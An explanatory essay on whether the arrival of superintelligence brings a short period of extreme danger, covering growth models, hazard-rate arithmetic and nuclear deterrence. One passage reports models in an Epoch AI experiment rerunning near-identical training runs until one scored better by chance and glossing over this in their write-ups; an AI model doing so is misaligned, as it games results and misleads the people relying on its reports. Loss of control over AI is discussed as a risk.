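# Surviving the transition to superintelligence and the security order that could follow it

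## The claim that superintelligence brings a dangerous interval

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare the possible gap between superintelligence and people to the one between people and fieldmice. Several writers expect the transition from AGI to superintelligence to be quick and to bring the most dangerous years humanity has faced. Military power could shift within months, weapons of mass destruction could become cheap, and the AI itself could escape human control. They argue that the danger will fall again if people get through those years.

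All such systems depend on compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Training produces the model weights, a large file of numbers that is the trained model. Training takes an enormous data centre, but anyone with access to the file can copy it, so a country that trails badly in research can still catch up by theft.

According to this argument, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, so the next generation of AI arrives sooner and takes over still more. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Companies and governments then apply the results to the rest of science and engineering, and a century's worth of technology, including weapons, arrives in a few years. Parliaments, armies and treaty negotiators still work at human speed and cannot keep up. Eventually the world either suffers an irreversible catastrophe or reaches a settled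 security situation in which the danger subsides. The transition period runs from the arrival of AI that can automate AI research to that settled situation, if it comes.

Doubt about a step in the argument is not always reassuring. Slow technical progress would give institutions time to adapt. But if the danger never subsided, surviving the first few years would do little to ensure survival later.

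### An old idea with a shorter clock

The worry about a uniquely dangerous age predates modern AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), wrote of a "time of perils" that some technological civilisations pass through safely and others do not survive. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity could outlive its most dangerous period by acting wisely over the next few centuries. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at one in six over the coming hundred years, and ranked AI as the largest source. All three were thinking in generations. The idea of a much faster transition came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

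Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined the two ideas in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024. He expected automated research to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, and concluded that the United States needed a government programme to stay ahead.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asks the reader to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, who appear in one country around 2027 and think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have to ask whether this country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, and whether a dictator controlled it. Even a peaceful country might wreck the global economy or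 change the world too fast. Amodei thinks the odds of getting through are good and rejects the argument from first principles that AI must turn on people. He has inside knowledge of the technology, but his company also sells it and benefits if people believe it is both immensely powerful and survivable.

### How a century could fit into a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest arithmetic for the compression. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen roughly tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends can increase the number of AI workers at a given skill level 25-fold a year.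 While AI does only a small share of the world's research, that growth has little effect on total research effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, which the paper calls parity, the total starts to grow at the AI rate.

The cautious scenario begins at parity and assumes that power shortages have by then stopped training runs from getting any bigger, and that AI gives no special boost to AI research. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running models still doubles each year, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years. In the aggressive scenario, AI accelerates its own development and effort grows 25-fold a year.

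Ten million times the effort does not buy ten million times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a type of function familiar from growth economics, which in its general form reads:

g = c · R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so ten teams find less than ten times as much as one. Dividing by A^β, with β above zero, accounts for "fishing out": people make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. With both kinds of diminishing returns, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, which is slightly less than doubling every year.

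They round that up to 1,000 and add another factor of ten, because experiments and drug trials do not speed up just because thinking gets cheap. The requirement is then 10,000-fold, and the cautious scenario exceeds it a thousand times over. (One later passage gives the cautious figure as ten billion-fold, which contradicts the paper's own table. The argument goes through with the smaller number.)

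The margin is so wide that the exact value of any single growth rate hardly matters. The argument depends much more on two assumptions. The first is that parity will arrive, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and quite possible within one. The second is that AI thinking can substitute for human research, including laboratory work. They answer the concern about laboratory work by arguing that AI could devote the equivalent of millions of researcher-years to designing the most informative experiments, and that robots could later run more of them. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly while particle physics stalled.

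That last reply helps less when the subject is security, because a century of progress in mathematics and five years of progress in metallurgy might average out to a great deal without producing a new missile. The effect on war depends on which fields speed up. On this account, the first would be those where most of the work is done on computers, so hacking and computational biology would speed up well before submarine technology.

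### What AI already does for AI research

Evidence from late 2026 supports the first step, that AI speeds up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been climbing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

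Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. The published scores can be interpreted in several ways. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Ord also reached 1.4, but for a different reason. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and large runs tend to produce a one-off jump that is weak evidence about the trend. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports this objection and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were never the main basis for the finding, only the part that was not redacted. That is a fair reply, but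 the public has to trust METR's judgement to accept it. Anthropic has since given the finding some support, according to Rodriguez, by saying in its stock-market filing that it has crossed its safety policy's threshold of two years of progress in one.

AI is much less impressive when it has to work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much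 it slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they glossed over this in their write-ups. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, still fell short of its result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

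This result comes from one task with one demanding comparison, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. But a separate pair of case studies, reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, supports the same conclusion. Agents took on research questions that human teams had already worked through, and the human authors rejected both resulting papers.

The findings from Anthropic and Epoch conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's concern skilled people using AI, including unreleased models, while Epoch's concern released models working without human guidance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents' abilities also vary by task. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) that its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at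 monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in data to August, OpenAI still rarely used agents for high-level planning. People still choose what to work on, and AI has not yet reached parity, the point at which the century-in-a-decade calculation begins.

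Progress in mathematics is a reason not to take much comfort from that. AI has resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a million-dollar prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam argues that narrow superintelligence is already emerging in the formal parts of mathematics because a machine can check proofs perfectly and can therefore practise without limit. Parts of AI research are similar, since researchers can test whether a training method raises a score, but they have no such test for deciding which score is worth raising.

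### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A one-off doubling of speed would be remarkable, but an explosion would require each gain to produce a further gain at least as large. Whether that would happen is an open question.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose half of progress comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling output with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour (three squared). Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries are running out. Anthropic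 employees, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at around twelve times. If more capable models keep raising that multiplier, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The same arithmetic can also support scepticism. Doubling progress takes ten times the labour, and it takes even more as discoveries become harder to find. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it appears in current data just to sustain itself, though he still expects rapid progress and acknowledges that he may be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that, to meet this condition, every doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, many times in a row. Based on historical estimates, they think the odds that AI research meets the condition are roughly even.

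The philosopher David Thorstad is more doubtful. Rendall and colleagues list his "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025) among what may be the strongest sceptical work. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and Thorstad argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He argues that ideas get harder to find, and that a process with many steps is eventually limited by the step that nobody can speed up. More resources also need not produce proportionally more intelligence. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. A few years of rapid progress at Anthropic do not answer Thorstad's argument, because he is disputing growth that stays fast over many doublings.

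But the claim of a dangerous interval requires much weaker assumptions than the singularity hypothesis. MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario has no self-sustaining loop, and their model already assumes that new ideas get harder to find. Thorstad could be right to doubt runaway intelligence, and several decades of weapons research could still arrive in one decade. Of his objections, only the one about bottlenecks also applies to the dangerous interval, because it bears directly on the assumption that abundant AI thinking can make up for scarce laboratories.

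Forecasters still disagree widely, partly because they are forecasting different things. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can. That is a lower bar than AGI as defined here. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris, after reading the Anthropic findings, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Even Erdil's 20% is high for an event of this kind, and it justifies preparing for a fast transition, though not planning as if one were certain.

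### Slow institutions as hazard and as brake

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how the technology's rapid arrival would affect decision-making by imagining the last century at ten times its speed. In that version, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Because people would not speed up, the effect would be as if everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual rate.

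Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also think institutions change slowly, but they draw a different conclusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, so they expect slow institutions to make those effects slow. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is close to what the Epoch experiment found. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

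Which side is right depends on how many people must cooperate before a technology has any effect. A new drug needs trials, regulators, factories and doctors, however good the molecule is. Armies are slow too, and Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even the best ideas must get through procurement and production. But a cyberattack needs only one competent team and a target that has not fixed its software, and a thief with a copy of the model weights can use them without anyone's permission. The argument of Kapoor and colleagues is therefore strong against forecasts of overnight economic growth, moderately strong against forecasts of robot armies, and weak against threats that a small group can carry out alone.

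Anyone arguing that there will be a dangerous interval therefore has to make the case separately for each threat, starting with its cause, because a sudden military advantage, a cheap weapon and an AI outside human control would develop on different timetables and require different defences. They also have to explain what would end the danger, since hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safer one follows. Someone would also have to manage the transition, which could be a government that gains a lead, rivals that restrain each other by threatening sabotage, or states that agree to slow down and accept inspections.

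## How long the danger can last and still be survived

The hazard rate is the chance of irreversible catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the hazard then drops to 0.01%, the chance of surviving another 1,000 years is about 90%, which makes the chance of surviving the whole period about 74%. If the hazard stays at 2%, the chance of surviving those 1,000 years is roughly one in 600 million.

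These rates are invented, since nobody can measure the real one, but they are not outlandish. A risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years, close to the one in six that Ord gives for a whole century.

Even a low hazard adds up over time. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37%, and the chance of lasting 100,000 is about one in 20,000. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk, meaning the hazard added up over all future time. This probability is above zero only if X is finite, so the hazard has to keep falling fast enough to keep the total bounded. A hazard of 0.01% a year would be a very good result for someone worried about the next few generations, but it is far too high for someone whose argument depends on a future of millions of years.

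Doubling the length of the dangerous period improves the odds of survival only if it more than halves the yearly hazard. Twenty years at 1% leave about an 82% chance of survival, the same as ten years at 2%. Those who want to delay superintelligence, such as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in Axios' *First look* (2026), expect society to use the time to solve problems. Those solutions would have to lower the yearly hazard enough to offset the extra years of exposure.

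### Danger per year and danger per step

The danger discussed so far accumulates with time, as it does with nuclear missiles on alert, where every year brings another chance of a false alarm. Other dangers come from a change that happens only once. If switching on a new kind of AI carries a 10% chance of disaster, preparing for five years instead of one does not raise that chance, and safety work done in the meantime can lower it.

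The transition to superintelligence probably involves both a one-off risk and a background hazard, and the balance between them strongly affects whether delay improves the chance of survival. If a ten-year wait with a background hazard of 1% a year ends in a one-off risk of 10%, the chance of survival is 81%. Waiting another ten years cuts it to 74% if nothing else changes. To break even, the extra decade would have to reduce the one-off risk from 10% to about 0.5%, or to about 8% if the background hazard were 0.2% a year. People who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore disagree about delay because their estimates of the background hazard differ.

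*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both risks in a model of a single leading AI company. Using an AI system of a given ability creates danger every month, and training a stronger one creates danger with each gain in ability, however quickly the gain comes. Slowing down therefore adds months of the first danger without reducing the second, unless safety research lowers the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. The risk can fall to 8% if the company first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the same development path with a delay of up to a year. Because the company's compute quadruples in a year, the delayed development uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety research.

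The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 8% depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses is unknown. The scenario requires research to reduce the final model's hazard to about 1/57 of what it would otherwise be. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule could keep both the monthly risk and the delay within their limits.

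Waiting also means that more of the people alive today will die of age and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today. On those terms, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and in many versions of the model the best course is to move quickly and pause briefly near the end. Anyone who also cares about later generations should be willing to wait longer, because deaths from old age during a delay do not end humanity.

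### Why a dangerous world can be worth less effort

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts runaway machine intelligence, argues counterintuitively in *High risk, low reward* that, under many assumptions, humanity should not spend more on survival just because it is in more danger.

He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and extinction ends everything. Let W be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r humanity survives the century, gains v and then faces the same prospect again, so

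W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risk unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survival is worth v + W, which simplifies to v/r, so the action is worth fr × v/r = fv, regardless of r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after surviving is shorter.

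Thorstad then tries to save the intuition by changing the assumptions. If the value of each century grows as the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 present centuries when r is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when r is 20%. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, starting from 20%, is worth five-ninths of one century. High risk still lowers the value of these reductions because Thorstad assumes it will continue.

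What does rescue it is the assumption that the danger is temporary. Let the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop to a much lower level, and let V_safe be the value of the future from then on. The action is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) · f · V_safe.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance that this century's effort saves humanity and that humanity then survives the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human existence.

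| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and has a long life to look forward to if they survive, so they should do almost anything to improve their odds. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time.

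Writers on AI describe a dangerous period of years or decades, while Thorstad's shortest case lasts two centuries. If all the danger falls within this century, then N = 1 and the second term becomes r · f · V_safe, which rises with r. More danger now then means more reason to act, as common sense suggests. In general, r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r = 1/N, so with ten dangerous centuries ahead, raising the risk above about 10% per century weakens the case for acting.

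The risk also has to fall steeply. The 0.01% a year in the opening example, which sounded very safe, comes to about 1% a century and belongs in the top row of the table. Even if only one dangerous century comes before risk falls to that level, cutting a 20% risk in that century by a tenth is worth about two centuries. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value some philosophers claim for preventing extinction, the claim Thorstad set out to attack.

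Governments could justify a very large budget for reducing extinction risk without counting the astronomical value of the far future. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 160 million lives in expectation. Thorstad's result matters more for the choice between spending everything on the immediate danger and keeping something back to make the period afterwards safe.

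### Whether the fall will come

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so their reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He considers the hope that humanity will grow wiser, but finds too little explanation of how that would work. Uniting the world's nations, for example, would make each decision-maker care about at most about twenty times as many people as a large country does now, and he thinks risk would have to fall by a factor orders of magnitude larger than that. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

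In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the hypothesis of a short dangerous period followed by safety is "probably false". Both versions leave out the argument that AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad explains in a footnote that the question is too large for the paper. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary, one reader objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis, and another replied that a paper should be about one thing. Both have a point, because the arithmetic holds whatever AI does, but "probably false" applies only to the versions of the hypothesis that Thorstad examined.

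David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a think tank, examined the version he left out. Bernard lists 18 premises that a strong form of it may need, and suggests low confidence in the whole. If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 held would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary.

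Many of them also have nothing to do with survival. The strong form holds that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than anything else, so it needs premises about the welfare of animals, the value of digital minds and the absence of aliens. Five of the 18 concern the fall in risk itself:

- AI that does what people intend can deal with the other threats to survival.
- It can also stop hostile AI.
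- It stays reliable indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No unforeseen danger appears.

If each of these five has a 75% chance of holding, and they are still treated as independent, the chance that all five hold is 24%. That is low for a plan on which everything depends, but it is not remote. Three of the five are about keeping AI reliable and in decent hands long after the first success, so much of the work lies there. How to do that is a question about the lasting order.

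In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell gives a different reply. He argues that the hypothesis need not be probable, because even a 1% chance that the future is enormously valuable makes its expected value enormous. Showing that the evidence is inconclusive is therefore not enough to dismiss the hypothesis. Thorstad's own model supports this. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterward, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries. If that scenario has only a 1% chance, and there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, the same cut is still worth about 2.1 centuries. That is about twenty times its value if the risk were certain to stay constant.

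Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that the 1% probability also needs an argument. Anyone can invent scenarios with vast stakes, and he offers one in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such stories deserve a minute probability, and he sees no reason to exempt one in which risk is very high now, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and doesn't rise again for a million years. At a probability of one in 100,000, the 200 centuries in the example shrink to 0.002. He adds that a defender who also makes this move about ethics and decision theory will run out of large numbers. In the comments, Yetter-Chappell replied that the carol scenario is far less credible than a temporary danger, and that the original paper had called the case inconclusive, which is a much weaker claim than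 calling the probability negligible.

Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive case for the hypothesis is no reason to ignore it, but Thorstad is also right that someone has to explain why 1% is a better estimate than one in 100,000. This is not very hard for the AI version, which includes a specific mechanism (AI strong enough to police other dangers) and a date by which people should begin to see it work. The claim that the danger would then stay away for a million years is much harder to defend, but a government deciding what to do this decade doesn't need to defend it.

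### Growing out of danger

Thorstad thinks the best argument he examined for a later fall in risk is economic. Aschenbrenner developed it some years before *Situational Awareness* and later revised it with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that faster technological progress often makes long-run survival more likely, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

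In their simplest model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The risk that humanity takes at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Adding this up over all levels gives the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves X. If X was infinite to begin with, catastrophe was certain anyway and speed did no harm. Stopping is fatal, because the hazard at the stopping point then runs for ever. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower this year's risk, they remark, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

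None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. For that they add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology A sets the most that society could consume, the planner lets it enjoy a share x of that, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

with δ̄ a constant. Technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. A poor society values every extra bit of consumption and has less of a future to lose, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard climbs. In a rich society another luxury adds little to life and death would cost more, so the planner gives up a growing share for safety. The hazard rises, peaks and declines. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution.

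The conclusion depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that β is greater than α, which means a society could always reduce the hazard by freezing its consumption and spending all further growth on safety. If this assumption is false, survival would require consumption to shrink towards zero. Aschenbrenner similarly warned in the original version that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and returns to research diminish quickly.

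The second assumption concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard estimate in macroeconomics. Such estimates come from ordinary choices about money, and they may not apply to a civilisation deciding how much consumption to give up for its own survival.

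Their worked example starts from a present hazard of 0.1% a year. With 2% growth, it peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. The decline after the peak is very slow. In the long run the hazard falls at a rate of

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate. With their numbers that is 0.4% a year, so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve, and most of the total risk comes after the peak. This is a time of perils lasting centuries. If AI raised growth tenfold and the formula still held, the halving time would drop to 17 years, which is why the model appeals to people who want to hurry. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the bargain in plain words: bigger risks each year, in exchange for fewer risky years.

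The bargain fails if safety improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Treaties, safety standards and public understanding may well improve at roughly their own pace, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of institutions in general. If so, faster technological progress would make the century more dangerous.

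For one-off risks, the answer depends on how the yearly risk changes with the speed of experimentation. The model multiplies the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where the exponent ζ measures the strength of this effect. If ζ is 1, doing the same experiments twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Going faster reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1. An optimal planner who is already spending on safety can raise this threshold, but that result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

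For AI, ζ could easily be above 1. Two companies racing each other skip tests that either would have run alone, and rushing to train the next model leaves less time to study the last one. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a best speed, the growth rate that minimises risk, which is typically positive and may be high. A passage from that version in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains why the best speed can be finite. When danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, going faster increases one-off risk, and society has to weigh that against the risk of lingering. This is a good argument against stopping for ever, but it offers little help in deciding whether to take two years or ten over a particular step, which is what people who argue about superintelligence mostly disagree about.

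Thorstad's main complaint about the original model was that danger came from consumption, whereas pessimists think it comes from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers the criticism. His other complaint, that the good results about policy assume the planner chooses well, still applies. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a world in which nobody mitigates the risk from transformative AI. In that world, faster growth simply raises the yearly chance of extinction.

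Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. That seems reasonable if the danger lasts for centuries, since societies would have time to correct mistakes. But an ordinary failure may be enough if the danger lasts only a few years, such as a legislature taking three years to pass a law. The planner in their model can also change safety spending at once and has no rivals, whereas a government that slows its own AI programme has to consider what a less careful country will do in the meantime.

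## Fast shifts in military power and the temptation to strike first

How much harm a less careful rival could do depends on its lead, meaning the time others would need to reach its present AI capability. In the worst case, the rival has a decisive strategic advantage, a margin of power large enough to impose its will on all others. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for the ability to set up a permanent world government and dictate the future. Pimpale proposes a more practical test, under which a state has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if its leaders might plausibly do so.

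This prospect gives both sides a reason to attack. The leader might strike to disarm its rivals while they are weak, and a rival might strike to stop the leader from getting that far. Whether either attack makes sense depends mainly on whether nuclear weapons still deter.

### The Gulf War as a model

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates the power of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. By his figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights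 that could see through darkness and dust. If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of ordinary progress.

The war is good evidence that fairly ordinary technology can make the size of an army almost irrelevant. But the coalition's armies had spent years buying that technology and training with it, and its aircraft bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A lead in AI produces designs first. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon stresses the difference between designing weapons and having them ready to use. Even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories, and then thousands of small decisions, before an army can fight with it. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains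 will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on the AI.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove this bottleneck by building more robot factories, until the leader has billions of drones. That may happen eventually, but the first factories would take time to build, and rivals would see them going up.

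The coalition also had the limited aim of getting Iraq out of Kuwait. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in an 80,000 Hours interview that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea can't make nuclear-armed North Korea give up anything its government cares about deeply, even though their combined economy is, by Winter-Levy's estimate, about a thousand times as large.

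The analogy therefore applies to China or Russia only if AI can also neutralise their nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it can. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that secretly sabotage missiles, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. To remove that capability, an attacker has to destroy the other side's weapons before launch, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot them down in flight.

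Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could combine faint traces from many sources, such as sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that satellites can detect. Winter-Levy describes this possibility but doubts it, because making even part of the ocean transparent would take an enormous number of underwater drones. Most of these drones have little endurance, and some would have to work in waters that the enemy patrols. Defenders can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a cruder suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could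 move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy can hunt them.

The attacker also has to destroy all the submarines at once. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

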